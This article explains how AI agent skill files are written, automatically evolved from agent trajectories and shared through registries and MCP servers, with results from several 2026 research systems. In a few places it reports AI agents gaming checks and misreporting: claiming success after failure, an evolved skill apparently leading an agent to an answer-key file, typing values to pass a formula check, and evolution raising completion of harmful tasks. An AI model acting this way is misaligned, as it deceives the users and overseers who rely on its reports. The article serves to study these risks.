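# Sharing learned procedures between AI agents through skill libraries, and how unsafe skills spread and are contained

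## What a skill is and how an agent uses one

An agent skill is a saved procedure that an AI agent can load and follow when a later task needs it. It is usually a page or two of written instructions, sometimes with a few small programs. Once somebody has worked out how to do a job, any agent with a copy of the files can do it the same way. Since late 2025, people and companies have shared these files in very large numbers, and agents have started to write them too. Because skills are so easy to copy, a good one can help thousands of agents, but one that contains a mistake or was written to do damage can spread just as easily.

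### The agent and its context window

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. The model reads and writes text, and some of what it writes is a request to use a tool, for example to run a command, open a file or fetch a web page. A program around the model, called the host, carries out the request and appends the result to the text. The model then reads the whole text again and picks its next step, and this repeats until it has a final answer.

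At each step, the model can take into account only what is in its context window, the text it can read at once. The window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the tool results so far. Its size is limited and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each new session starts with a fresh window. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 65 papers on reusable procedures for agents, begins with an example of the resulting waste, in which a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times works out the next fix from scratch.

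### When to use it, what to do, when to stop

The remedy is to keep the procedure outside the window and bring it back when a task needs it. Jiang and colleagues spell out what such a procedure has to contain. They define a skill as

*S* = (*C*, *π*, *T*, *R*)

where *C* settles when to use the skill, *π* what to do, and *T* when to stop, while *R* is the handle by which the agent calls it. Write *O* for the possible observations, *G* for the possible goals, *H* for the history of what the agent has seen and done, *A* for the basic actions open to it, and *Σ* for its skill library, the set of skills it can draw on. Then:

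- *C*: *O* × *G* → {0, 1} takes the current observation and goal and returns 1 if the skill fits. Working systems often compute a score between 0 and 1 and apply a threshold.
- *π*: *O* × *H* → *A* ∪ *Σ* picks the next step. Since that step may be another skill from *Σ*, skills can call skills.
- *T*: *O* × *H* × *G* → {0, 1} returns 1 once the skill has run its course, whether it succeeded or failed.
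- *R* = (name, parameters, returns) states what to call the skill, what to hand it and what comes back.

The argument for these four parts is that a skill doesn't work if any one is missing. Without *C*, the skill cannot be matched to a task, and without *T*, a caller does not know when to take over again. Without *R*, nothing else can invoke the procedure, and without *π*, there is only a label. *C*, *π* and *T* closely follow the "options" of reinforcement learning, which are policies with a set of states where they may start and a condition for ending. *R* adds an explicit interface.

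### The SKILL.md format

The skill files that people exchange are much looser than this definition. The common format, Agent Skills, comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its *Specification* defines a skill as a folder that contains at least a SKILL.md file. This file starts with labelled fields, followed by instructions in ordinary text. Only two fields are required, the name and the description. The name can have up to 64 characters (lowercase letters, digits and hyphens) and must match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The author can also add scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates or data files to the folder.

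A made-up skill for preparing a monthly sales report might have this folder:

```
monthly-report/
  SKILL.md
  scripts/totals.py
  references/house-style.md
```

and this SKILL.md:

```
---
name: monthly-report
description: Prepares the monthly sales report from the
  order export. Use when the user asks for the monthly
  report or for month-end sales figures.
---
1. Find the order export for the month the user names.
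2. Run scripts/totals.py on it. The script prints sales
   per region and counts the rows it could not read.
3. Read references/house-style.md, then write one page:
   totals first, then the largest changes since last month.
4. Save the page in the reports folder. Do not send it.
```

Stop when the page is in the folder and its totals match
the script's output. If the export is missing, or the
script could not read more than ten rows, stop and tell
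the user.
```

In terms of the four-part definition, the description corresponds to *C*, although it is a sentence the model interprets rather than a function with a fixed output. The numbered steps and the script are *π*. Only the name corresponds to *R*, because the format has no place for parameters or return values. The last paragraph is *T*, the stopping condition, and it is there only because the author of monthly-report thought to include it. The specification has no field for a stopping condition, and the sections it recommends for the body (step-by-step instructions, examples of inputs and outputs, common edge cases) do not include one. Jiang and colleagues allow the test for stopping to sit outside the skill, in whatever runs it. In practice, that often means the model decides for itself when it is done. This hardly matters for a sales report, but it would matter more for a skill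 that deletes old files or retries a failed payment.

Four more fields are optional. An author can name a licence, state what the skill needs to run (such as a certain version of Python or internet access), add free-form metadata such as an author and a version number, and list tools approved in advance for the skill to use. A valid skill therefore need not state who wrote it or which version it is. The specification marks the tool list as experimental and warns that support for it varies between agents. The validation program that comes with the format checks the labelled fields and the naming rules but not the instructions in the body, so monthly-report would pass with any instructions.

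### Loading in stages

An agent with many skills cannot keep them all in its context window, or at least not without serious drawbacks. The Agent Skills format therefore uses progressive disclosure, which means loading a skill in stages called discovery, activation and execution.

Suppose an agent has forty skills, including one called monthly-report. At startup, the host puts only the skills' names and descriptions into the system prompt. The specification estimates about 100 tokens for each skill, which makes roughly 4,000 in all. When the user asks for the September sales figures, the model matches the request to the monthly-report description and reads that skill's whole SKILL.md file. The specification recommends keeping the instructions under 5,000 tokens, and forty files of that length would take up 200,000 tokens if the host loaded them all at startup. The model then follows the steps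 and opens the house-style document only when it reaches step 3. Because the model opens such files only when it needs them, a skill can include far more material than would fit in the context window.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes the same sequence for a PDF skill. The model opens SKILL.md with an ordinary shell command. Because the user's task involves a form, it then reads a second file on filling in forms. Any agent that can read files and run commands can do the same.

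The agent thus chooses a skill based on a sentence or two written by the skill's author. *16 posts tagged “skills”*, a page of the software developer Simon Willison's blog, reproduces the instructions that OpenAI gives its coding agent Codex. They tell the model to treat the description as the main signal for whether a skill applies and, once it has opened SKILL.md, to read only as much as it needs to follow the workflow. The model can therefore choose a skill before seeing any of its procedure. It will use a skill for the wrong tasks if the description claims too much, and overlook a good skill if the description claims too little.

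An agent can run a skill's script without the model reading the code. When the agent gets to step 2 of monthly-report, it runs totals.py and gets back the printed totals. Anthropic's developer documentation states that only the output returns and that the code itself "never enters context". This way, the code uses no tokens however long it is, and it does the same thing every time, whereas a model adding up the figures itself is slow and may make mistakes. But the model then has only SKILL.md's description and the script's output to go on. If totals.py also changed the order file while adding it up, the printed totals would look the same. The agent could read the script first, since it is a plain file, but the format doesn't require it to. Anthropic's 2025 post instead advises anyone who installs a skill from a less trusted source to read the bundled files beforehand, paying particular attention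 to code.

### Tools, memories and weights

A tool performs one operation, such as reading a file or running a command, with fixed inputs and outputs, and makes no decisions. The monthly-report skill uses both of these tools and adds the order of the steps, the conditions and the point at which to stop. Jiang and colleagues compare the difference to that between a system call, a basic service an operating system offers, and a library routine built from such calls.

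Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services such as databases or online shops. A service's list of tools shows what the agent can do there, but not how to handle a particular job. ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* (2026) describes a feature that Anthropic released as a public beta on 24 November 2026 to fill this gap by letting an MCP server supply skills together with its tools. The skills update along with the server and the user installs nothing, which is convenient but also means that the agent's instructions can change without anyone on the user's side doing anything. Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias* points out that the announcement does not explain how anyone reviews these instructions.

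Memory, meaning a record of past events, is easier to tell apart from a skill. For example, "The September export lacked two days of orders" is a memory, while "Check the export for missing days before adding it up" belongs in a skill. Jiang and colleagues borrow psychology's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. An agent can turn the first kind of knowledge into the second, and much automatic skill writing works this way.

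A model's weights are the numbers set by training. A company could train a model on hundreds of good sales reports until it wrote them well without instructions, but the know-how would then be spread across the weights, where nobody could read it or remove a wrong step. A skill does not change the weights. Anyone can open monthly-report in a text editor, and if its owner deletes the folder, the agent's next session starts without it.

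*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of skill libraries that change over time, finds that researchers use "skill" to mean six different things: programs, written lessons, SKILL.md packages, adapters (small trained additions to a model's weights), stored records of past tasks, and labels for what an agent can do. In Li's comparison, adapters cannot be inspected as text and run only on a compatible base model. SKILL.md packages can be read, edited and moved from one model to another, so they are the natural choice for sharing between agents that run on different companies' models.

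### From Minecraft to a shared standard

Psychologists and computer scientists modelled stored procedures decades before language models existed. An early language-model agent that stored procedures was Voyager (2023), which played the video game Minecraft. Jiang and colleagues write that one part of the system proposed increasingly hard tasks, and when the agent completed a new one, its solution became a candidate for a library of code that it could use in later tasks. Research on such libraries grew slowly at first, then very fast. Of the 124 papers Li had collected by the end of May 2026, 2 date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from 2026.

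Anthropic launched its skill format in October 2025. The idea came from work on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) handled general work well but often lacked the procedures that a particular business follows. Within weeks, outside developers had written software that let rival agents read the same folders. VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches enterprise agent skills and opens the standard* reported that in December the developer Elias Judin found OpenAI already using files with the same names, fields and layout. Anthropic published the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025, and by 20 December OpenAI had added skills to its Codex documentation. *Level Up Your Agents* (O'Keefe, 2026) announced Google's official collection of skills for its cloud products on 22 April 2026.

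On 22 October 2026, Anthropic donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up in 2025 with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The donation included the name, the logo, the web domain and the project's home on the code-hosting site GitHub. By Anthropic's count, more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the standard by then. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain it as individuals.

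The company also reported 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones writes in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's welcome to the project, that both figures come from a single registry, skills.sh, over seven months. The figures exclude skills shared inside companies or elsewhere on the web, and agents may never have used some of the skills that were installed.

A skill written in a common format can still work differently on different agents. Griffiths (2026), in *Build once, run on any agent*, notes that the files are portable but the tools and permissions are specific to the host. One agent might run totals.py immediately, another might ask the user first, and a third might not have Python.

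The standard is still young. When it came out, Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called it "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". He pointed to the metadata field, which products may fill as they like, and the list of approved tools, which they may or may not support. The specification still contains both passages and has no version number. The roadmap Anthropic proposed at the handover included versioned releases, a formal process for proposing changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills.

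## How agents write skills from their own experience

In most deployments a person still writes each skill, as Chalef, Evans and colleagues note in *Learning by Doing* (2026). Li points out that the author has to spend time on this before anyone knows which skills will matter. Skill evolution automates the writing. As the agent does its ordinary work, a program turns its trajectories (the records of each request, the agent's actions, the results and the final answer) into new or revised skills.

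### The update rule

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, write one round of skill evolution as

*L*(*t*+1) = *E*(*L*(*t*), *Q*(*t*), *T*(*t*))

Here *t* is the round number, *L*(*t*) is the skill library at the start of round *t*, *Q*(*t*) is the set of tasks the agent works on in that round, and *T*(*t*) is the set of trajectories from those tasks. This *T* is different from the stopping condition *T* in the definition of a skill. *E* is the evolution method, usually a mixture of language-model calls and ordinary code. It produces *L*(*t*+1), the library the agent retrieves skills from in the next round, so what the agent does in one round affects how it works in the next.

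A round can be any size. Mao and colleagues update the library after every three tasks, while other researchers collect hundreds of trajectories before each update. *E* can do more than add skills. Li lists ten operations, including refining a skill, merging two, splitting one and pruning those that no longer help, and finds that almost no system has all ten.

The formula has no term for whether the tasks went well. That information has to come with the trajectories or from a judgement inside *E*, and its source matters a great deal.

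### From ten actions to five steps

Suppose an agent that does not yet have the monthly-report skill gets a request for the September sales report. In this made-up trajectory, it takes ten actions:

1. It lists the files in the exports folder.
2. It opens the file orders-2026-09.
3. It runs totals.py on the file. The script cannot read 214 rows.
4. It deletes those rows from a copy and runs the script again. The total is far below August's.
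5. It looks at the deleted rows and sees that they all come from the Lyon shop, which writes 12,50 for 12.50.
6. It makes a fresh copy and changes the decimal commas to points.
7. It runs the script on this copy, and the script reads every row.
8. It opens the August report.
9. It writes a page with the totals and the largest changes since August.
10. It saves the page as 2026-09 in the reports folder.

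Once the trajectory is collected, the evolution method has to judge whether the task succeeded. The agent's own report is weak evidence, since agents sometimes report success after a failure. The service that Chalef and colleagues describe therefore records whether each outcome was unchecked, reported only by the agent, or confirmed by a tool, an authorised person or an outside system. Only a confirmed success can support a new skill. For the sales report, someone in accounting might confirm that the totals match the ledger.

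Next, the method extracts the steps that mattered. A language model can do this by reading the trajectory, and here it would probably drop actions 3 to 5, which led only to the diagnosis. *Reflect After Failure* (2026) instead describes a counting method, which saves a routine only if it occurs in at least *m* task attempts and a large enough share of those attempts succeeded. With *m* = 3 and a threshold of 80%, a routine that occurred in five attempts, four of them successful, would qualify. Counting filters out one-off tricks, but it can keep a step that occurs in every successful attempt without contributing anything. Listing the files may be such a step.

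The method then replaces particulars with variables, so that "September" becomes "the month the user names". This makes the skill reusable and also keeps private data out of it, because a trajectory may contain customers' names or passwords. The written skill might have five steps:

```
1. Find the order export for {month}.
2. In a copy, change decimal commas to decimal points.
3. Run totals.py on the copy. Check that it read every row.
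4. Open the report for the month before {month} and find
   the largest changes.
5. Write one page, totals first, and save it as {month}
   in the reports folder.
```

The skill now works for any month, and the next agent will not waste time deleting rows. But the skill no longer records that step 2 was added because of one shop's habit, or that the agent found this habit by looking at the rows. If another shop writes 1,250 for one thousand two hundred and fifty, step 2 turns it into 1.250, the script reads every row without an error, and the report understates the shop's sales a thousandfold. An agent working from scratch might have looked at the rows first. One trajectory gives little evidence about when a step will give the wrong result.

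Chalef and colleagues found a similar loss in AppWorld, a set of programming tasks that use nine simulated apps. In one scenario, some variants involved items the user had "liked and downloaded", while others involved items the user had "liked or downloaded". Their compiler kept only one of the two rules, and in two of the nine model configurations the agent did worse on this scenario with skills than without them.

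The remaining steps are to test the skill, store it, and later revise or delete it. The new text is only a candidate until it passes testing, and Li considers the boundary between candidates and admitted skills the most important one in the process, because plausible candidates are easy to produce. Systems test skills in very different ways. *Selm* (2026) describes a system that validates the whole changed library, since a new skill can affect tasks that other skills used to handle. The method in *Reflect After Failure* runs static checks, which examine a routine without executing it, and then stores the routine on a trial basis.

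Later tasks provide evidence for revising skills. In *Skill-V* (2026), each skill is a versioned contract that experience can contradict. A failed task can prompt a new skill, and a mismatch between the contract and what happened prompts a change to the skill's boundaries. In the decimal comma example, that could mean limiting step 2 to the Lyon shop, provided somebody notices the wrong total. Li also describes a system, PSN, that undoes a tentative change if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%.

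### Skill-Pro

*Skill-Pro* (Mi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a few general skills and improves them through use. After a batch of tasks, a language model reads every trajectory in which a skill was active and suggests any changes needed to the skill's starting condition, steps and stopping condition. The model then uses the suggestions that recur across the batch to write several candidate versions of the skill.

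One of their trajectories comes from the game Mastermind, in which the player has to find a hidden code, here four different digits from 1 to 6. After each guess, the player learns how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the code. The agent submitted ten guesses, four of which repeated earlier ones, and the last repeat ended the game. The model attributed this to the agent keeping no record of its moves, and suggested checking every guess against a list of earlier ones.

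That is good advice, but a diagnosis from a trajectory can find a real fault and overlook a larger one, as this one did. The answers to the first four different guesses had already ruled out every code except 3 5 1 6, yet the agent went on to guess 2 3 5 6. The suggested procedure asks for a guess that fits the feedback only when the agent's first idea is a repeat.

A gate then decides whether a candidate enters the library. It plays no new games. Instead, it goes back over the recorded actions and asks how likely the model would have been to take each one with the candidate in its context. For the action *a* at step *t*, taken in situation *s*, the gate computes the ratio

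*ρ*(*t*) = *P*(*a* | *s*, candidate) / *P*(*a* | *s*, old skill)

It also computes an advantage *A*(*t*), which is the reward the agent collected from that step on, minus a running average. The candidate's score is the average, over all recorded steps, of

min( *ρ*(*t*) · *A*(*t*), clip(*ρ*(*t*), 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) · *A*(*t*) )

where "clip" keeps the ratio within a narrow band around 1. Suppose *ε* is 0.2 and a candidate raises the probability of a good action, with an advantage of 0.5, from 0.2 to 0.3. The ratio is 1.5, but the gate counts it as 1.2, so the action contributes 0.6 instead of 0.75. A candidate therefore gains little by moving far from the behaviour that produced the data. The formula comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method for training model weights, which uses it to keep each update small. Skill-Pro admits only the candidate with the highest score, and only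 if that score is above zero.

After a good batch, a candidate skill can pass the threshold of zero without being an improvement. An unchanged skill has a ratio of 1 at every step, so its score is the average advantage, which is positive whenever the batch went better than the running average. The gate also cannot reward a good move that no recorded game contains.

Still, the gate seems to matter a great deal. Mi and colleagues let the model Gemma-2-9B play Mastermind with parts of the system removed, and averaged the reward over 50 games:

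| Version | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Full Skill-Pro | 0.606 |
| Neutral summaries instead of diagnoses | 0.530 |
| Starting skills only, no evolution | 0.482 |
| No gate | 0.453 |
| Oldest skills deleted first, whatever their score | 0.439 |
| No skills | 0.388 |

With either the gate or deletion by score removed, the evolved library did worse than the unmodified starting skills. Rewards varied widely between games (standard deviations around 0.2), so the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. But these figures provide no evidence that writing more skills helps if nothing filters them.

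The full Skill-Pro system's library had 816 tokens, compared with 40,000 or more for the rival memory systems. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Qwen3-32B completed 90% of the training tasks and 91% of unfamiliar ones with Skill-Pro, compared with 31% and 26% without any memory. An older method that stores workflows reached 70% and 90%, so Skill-Pro was barely ahead of it on unfamiliar tasks. On a test of calling software functions correctly, Skill-Pro scored 43% and the best baseline scored 38%.

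### Trace2Skill

Skill-Pro revises skills as the agent works. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead collects all the trajectories first, then condenses them into one skill folder. It starts with either a skill that a person wrote or a draft that a model produced from general knowledge. An agent works through a set of tasks with this skill, and each trajectory is marked correct or incorrect.

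Separate analysts, which are also language models, then examine the trajectories in parallel, and each proposes a patch, which is a small edit to the skill. The success analyst reads a trajectory once and notes what worked. The error analyst can open the files the agent produced, compare them with the right answer and test a fix. It discards any failure it cannot explain.

The patches then go through rounds of merging. If each merge combines up to *B* patches, then *P* patches need log(*P*)/log(*B*) rounds, rounded up. With *B* = 32, for example, 323 patches would take two rounds. The merging model removes duplicates, resolves conflicts and favours edits derived independently from many trajectories. Rare cases go into separate reference files. In one run with 323 patches, four procedures dominated, each cited in between 16% and 55% of the patches. One was to recalculate a spreadsheet's formulas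 after writing to it and then read back the results.

The main test used 200 spreadsheet tasks for writing the skill and another 200 for measuring it. Qwen3.5-122B solved 28% of the second set without a skill, 48% with Anthropic's spreadsheet skill and 70% after Trace2Skill had revised that skill. Anthropic's skill cut the smaller Qwen3.5-35B's score from 19% to 10%, but a version revised from the small model's own trajectories raised it to 30%. In a separate test with questions about scanned documents, learning from just 50 examples raised the larger model's score from 70% to 93% on the remaining 5,299.

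The gains were uneven, however. The small model wrote one skill by revising a model-written draft, using only its failed attempts at spreadsheet editing. That skill raised the larger model's score on questions about Wikipedia tables from 24% to 81%, but lowered its score on one measure of spreadsheet editing by 7.7 points. When the larger model revised Anthropic's skill using only its own successful attempts, its score on the Wikipedia questions fell by 10.4 points.

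With the larger model and failed trajectories only, merging all patches at once took about 3 minutes and reached 66% on the spreadsheet tasks, while updating the skill after every trajectory took about an hour and reached 62%. Ni and colleagues also tried adding one patch at a time, always choosing the one that helped most on a small validation set. Scores rose at first, then levelled off below the result of applying all patches, partly because patches that fixed some tasks broke others.

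By default, Trace2Skill checks the format of the finished folder but does not run the new skill on test tasks before agents use it. It relies instead on the number of trajectories that support each edit. A more thorough search for the best combination of patches improved most scores, but testing each combination on its own round of tasks takes a lot of compute.

### Learning by Doing

The error analyst has access to the right answers in a benchmark, but a company's agent usually has no answer key. Its trajectories also contain text from customers and outside websites. Zep Agent Skills is a service built around deciding which evidence to trust. Chalef and colleagues, who describe and evaluate it, work at Zep AI, which sells it.

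A model called the Reflector proposes a new skill or a change to an existing one and must cite the recorded events that support each claim. Ordinary code checks that the cited events exist, and a second model, the Curator, decides whether they support each claim. Failed attempts can be used to show how a procedure goes wrong, but not to support a step in it. The service counts a failure and its successful retry as one piece of evidence. It applies stricter checks to a skill that rests on a single piece, such as requiring that the skill contain no identifiers from its source.

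The service never runs a candidate skill, because that would require a sandbox and working credentials for every customer's systems. A customer can run its own tests and make admission depend on them. Otherwise the service admits a candidate automatically once it passes the checks, unless the customer has asked for human approval. After that, each use with a confirmed outcome changes the skill's weight in search results:

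*w* = (*k* · *n*/(*n*+1) + *s*) / (*k* + *u*)

where *n* is the number of independent pieces of evidence behind the skill, *u* the number of uses with a confirmed outcome, *s* the number of those that succeeded, and *k* a constant that sets how slowly the weight moves. With *k* = 4, a skill based on one task starts at 0.5. Three confirmed successes raise it to 0.71, and three failures lower it to 0.29. A skill that keeps failing thus sinks in the results before anyone has found out what is wrong with it.

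In the main evaluation, Claude Opus 5.5, as the teacher, worked through three sets of tasks: customer service at a simulated bank, the AppWorld tasks, and office operations under written company policies. The service compiled skills from the teacher's confirmed successes, and three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without those skills. The skills raised the pass rate in all 26 combinations of model, task set and reasoning effort (how long a model may think before it answers), by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. At medium effort, Claude Haiku 5.5's pass rate on the banking tasks rose from 21% to 37%. Only four of the eight gains on the banking tasks remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several at once.

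These figures mostly show that a cheap model can repeat what an expensive one has already done. The skills added 17 points on average on banking tasks that the teacher had solved in all four attempts. They added 0.6, which is indistinguishable from zero, on tasks it had never solved, because there was no confirmed success to compile into a skill.

A smaller experiment in ALFWorld is better evidence that such skills carry over to new tasks. The small model Qwen3-8B played 204 games, the service compiled 22 skills from them, and the same model then played in rooms it had never seen. When the prompt contained one fixed example game, which often showed a different kind of chore, the skills raised the model's success rate from 43% to 75%. When the example matched the chore, they raised it from 75% to 83%. So the skills helped more when the prompt did not already contain a suitable procedure.

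### What the success signal leaves out

All three systems learn from a judgment of the result. Trace2Skill uses a mark for correctness, Skill-Pro uses a reward, and Zep's service uses whatever a verifier confirms. In the office tasks used to evaluate Zep's service, the verifier was a set of queries that checked only the final state of the database.

The sales example shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent had stopped after action 4 and written its report without the 214 rows. If the check only tests whether there is a report in the folder, this counts as a success, and the evolution method may well save "delete rows the script cannot read" as a useful step. If the check compares the totals with the ledger, the same trajectory is a failure and the step becomes a warning. If the agent had instead uploaded the whole export to an unknown website to convert the commas, both checks would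 pass, because neither covers how the agent got its result.

Verdicts can also be wrong or hard to interpret. The lost game of Mastermind still earned a reward of 0.75, probably because the last guess had three of the four digits in place. To compare with their diagnoses, Mi and colleagues also had a model write a neutral summary of that game, and the model wrote that the player had guessed the code on the tenth turn. A method that learned from this summary would have mistaken a disqualification for a win. Outside confirmation reduces the problem but does not remove it. Chalef and colleagues write that their service authenticates the source of a verdict but does not prove that the verdict is true.

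An evolution method can account for how a task was done only if someone measures that separately. Mao and colleagues did so for 21 combinations of agents and evolution methods, mixing some harmful tasks with ordinary ones. Judged by the ordinary tasks alone, evolution mostly looked like an improvement, since it raised their completion rate in 15 combinations. But it also raised the completion rate on harmful tasks in 17.

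## How skills reach other agents

A skill an agent writes stays in that agent's library until a person or program copies it elsewhere. A company can pool all its agents' experience in a shared repository and send every change to all of them. An author can publish skill files in a registry for strangers to install, and an online service can supply skills over the same connection it uses to provide tools. A copied skill has no effect until the receiving agent picks it for a task.

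### SkillClaw

The shared repository can run with almost no human effort. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. The paper argues for pooling because one user rarely produces enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix that suits only that user. For example, the Lyon shop's agent would never find out that its step for decimal commas ruins another shop's figures, but an agent at that other shop might if somebody there noticed the wrong total.

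During the day, each user's agent uploads its full trajectories, because most faults in a skill are procedural, such as a missing check, and do not show in the final answer. A program then groups the trajectories by the skills they used, with a separate group for those that used none. When a skill works for some users and fails for others, comparing their trajectories suggests where the skill breaks but does not prove it, because the tasks and computers differ too. Ma and colleagues call this comparison a "natural ablation", which is too generous because it implies that only the skill is under test.

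Next, a language-model agent called the evolver reads each group along with the relevant skill. It can edit the skill, rewrite only its description, create a separate skill, or change nothing. Its instructions are to keep the steps that worked in successful trajectories and correct those that failed. It must also consider whether the skill was at fault. For example, if a skill gives the right port number for a service but the agent guessed another, the evolver should leave the skill unchanged. In the group that used no skill, it looks for recurring procedures that the library does not cover yet.

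At night, the system tests each candidate on users' idle machines. It takes relevant tasks from the day's trajectories, runs them with the old and new versions of the skill, and has a model compare the results for task success and stability. If the new version does better, every agent receives it the next day. If not, the system stores it without deploying it. Nobody has to approve a change, and users do not see it happen. The test is itself risky because it runs unproven instructions with a full set of tools in a real user's environment. Zep's service avoids this risk by never running candidates.

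Ma and colleagues simulated eight users over six days. The tasks came from WildClawBench, a set of 60 long tasks in six categories, and the model Qwen3-Max did everything: the tasks, the evolving and the nightly comparisons. They report scores for four of the categories:

| Category | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
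| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Creative synthesis | 11.6% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Safety and alignment | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 32.0% | 32.0% |

Most of the increase came after the first night, from modest changes. In the social interaction category, the evolver turned a skill for summarising workplace chat messages into a strict sequence of steps. In the search and creative categories, it added checks that the input files and folders existed. The safety category includes tests of prompt injection and data leaks, but its accepted skills were about Git, a program for managing versions of code. They covered what to do when an upload fails for lack of credentials and how to copy a repository into the right folder.

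The later increases are harder to credit to skill evolution. Counting each category separately, there were 24 nights. The evolver wrote something new on 19 of them, and the validator accepted it 6 times. On the other 5 nights, the validator retested the unchanged skills and marked them "Accept" twice and "Reject" three times. The increases in search on day 4 and in safety on day 5 each followed one of the two accepted retests, so the same skills had scored higher than before. The safety score had stayed the same after three nights of accepted changes.

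Ma and colleagues argue that the deployed skills cannot get worse over time because the system accepts only improvements. But this argument depends on a comparison that gives different results for identical skills. The table also seems to carry the best result forward from day to day, in which case it could not have shown a decline. The experiment had no comparison group whose agents each learned alone, so it does not show how much pooling contributed.

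A smaller test suggests that shared skills help more with missing details than with judgement. After one round of evolution, the score on a report-saving task rose from 28% to 100%, because the agent had lacked only details such as the required location and format. The score on a basic extraction task rose from 22% to 70%. On a task about working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, the score rose only from 41% to 48%.

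In one case study, an agent had to write a program that finds objects in test images. The evolved skill included an instruction to look for useful files nearby, and one file the agent found was called gt_boxes.json. Ma and colleagues do not describe its contents, but "gt" commonly stands for "ground truth", meaning the correct answers. If the file did contain the answers, the agent had learned from the skill to look for the answer key. A validator that compares task success would miss this and favour sending the skill to every user.

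### Version chains and rollback

An update that can reach everyone overnight should be easy to reverse. *MindMemOS* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Huawei that keeps an ordered record of each skill's versions, called a version chain. When a user registers a skill, the system stores its text, the version it was based on, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. It then syncs the skill across all the user's devices and agents. If version 3 of monthly-report turns out to be wrong, the user can roll back to version 2.

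The system also links each trajectory to the exact skill versions the agent loaded, so a failure of version 2 does not count against version 3. Once a version has enough trajectories, a model plans improvements and turns them into edits, which ordinary code applies to produce the next version. Liang and colleagues describe no test that a new version must pass before the system sends it out. If there is none, the system relies heavily on rollback, which helps only after somebody has noticed a problem.

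The system was tested on 400 spreadsheet tasks, with a round of evolution after every 40. The agent solved 51% of the tasks without a skill and 48% with the skill it started from. It solved 55% when the skill evolved from trajectories alone, and 57% when the evolution method also had the task scores. Spreadsheet programs save a formula together with its last computed value, and the automatic check read those values, so an agent could pass more easily by typing in numbers instead of formulas. The scores unexpectedly helped here, because the skill evolved with them included a warning to keep formulas that the user had asked for. Both evolved skills more than doubled the number of tokens the agent used.

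### Public registries

In most registries, authors upload finished skills and users decide what to install. The registries do not learn from users' trajectories. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 700,000 skills on SkillsMP, 300,000 on SkillNet, 90,000 on skills.sh, 80,000 on SkillHub and 40,000 on ClawHub. The survey covers research up to April 2026, and by October the reported figure for skills.sh was 1 million. Adding up these figures would be misleading because one skill can appear in several places. For example, according to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, other directories may list and search ClawHub's skills, but should link back to the original entry and must not copy entries that moderators have blocked.

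ClawHub is OpenClaw's skill registry. Authors publish a skill there with a single command, and the registry keeps every version they upload. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish. OpenClaw said this rule was meant to slow down abuse without blocking legitimate contributors. The minimum age seems to have doubled since then, because a user's publishing guide on ClawHub lists an error message for accounts less than 14 days old. Neither rule would stop a malicious author who is willing to wait. OpenClaw also checks releases and can withhold them.

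OpenAI's plugins are packages that can contain skills. Its *Submit plugins* requires publishers to have a verified individual or business identity. Publishers can submit a package only after automatic scans of its skills finish successfully. Verifying identities makes it harder for a banned author to return under another name, but it does not improve the skills.

To install a skill, a user typically runs one command. The documentation of ext-apps, a code repository of the Model Context Protocol project, gives this example, which works with several coding agents:

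```
npx skills add modelcontextprotocol/ext-apps
```

The command names a repository but no version. Registries commonly handle this with a label such as "latest". Stacklok's *Understanding skills* describes a registry where the label moves automatically whenever an author publishes a newer version, but users can still request a specific one. Requesting a fixed version keeps the author from changing the skill a user receives, but the user also misses corrections.

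ClawHub has thousands of skills, so ranking strongly affects which ones users find. OpenClaw uses stars (a user's mark of approval) and downloads to improve the ranking. A high rank is itself likely to bring a skill more downloads. OpenClaw also advises publishers to put likely search terms in a skill's name, summary and tags, which gives publishers considerable influence over who finds their work.

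Popularity figures can also mislead. The skills.sh page for OpenAI's *chatgpt-app-submission* (2026), a skill that helps developers prepare an app for review, shows 9 installations and 5,100 GitHub stars. The stars are for the whole repository that contains the skill, so they are weak evidence of how many people tried or liked the skill itself.

Companies can avoid leaving the choice of skills to individual users. JFrog's *skills repositories* offers private registries that use the same protocol as ClawHub, and Stacklok suggests that a central team approve a set of skills for all the company's agents. An employee's agent then gets skills from colleagues or from the approved set, and the central team decides on new versions.

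### Skills supplied by MCP servers

Skills can also come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that supply an agent's tools. An online shop's server might pair its refund tool with a skill that covers when a refund is due and what to check first. The specification for this is SEP-2640, the Skills extension to MCP. The MCP project merged the final version on 13 September 2026, according to the charter of the working group that maintains the extension. Support is optional, and in October IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, described support among clients (the programs that connect an agent to servers) as still early.

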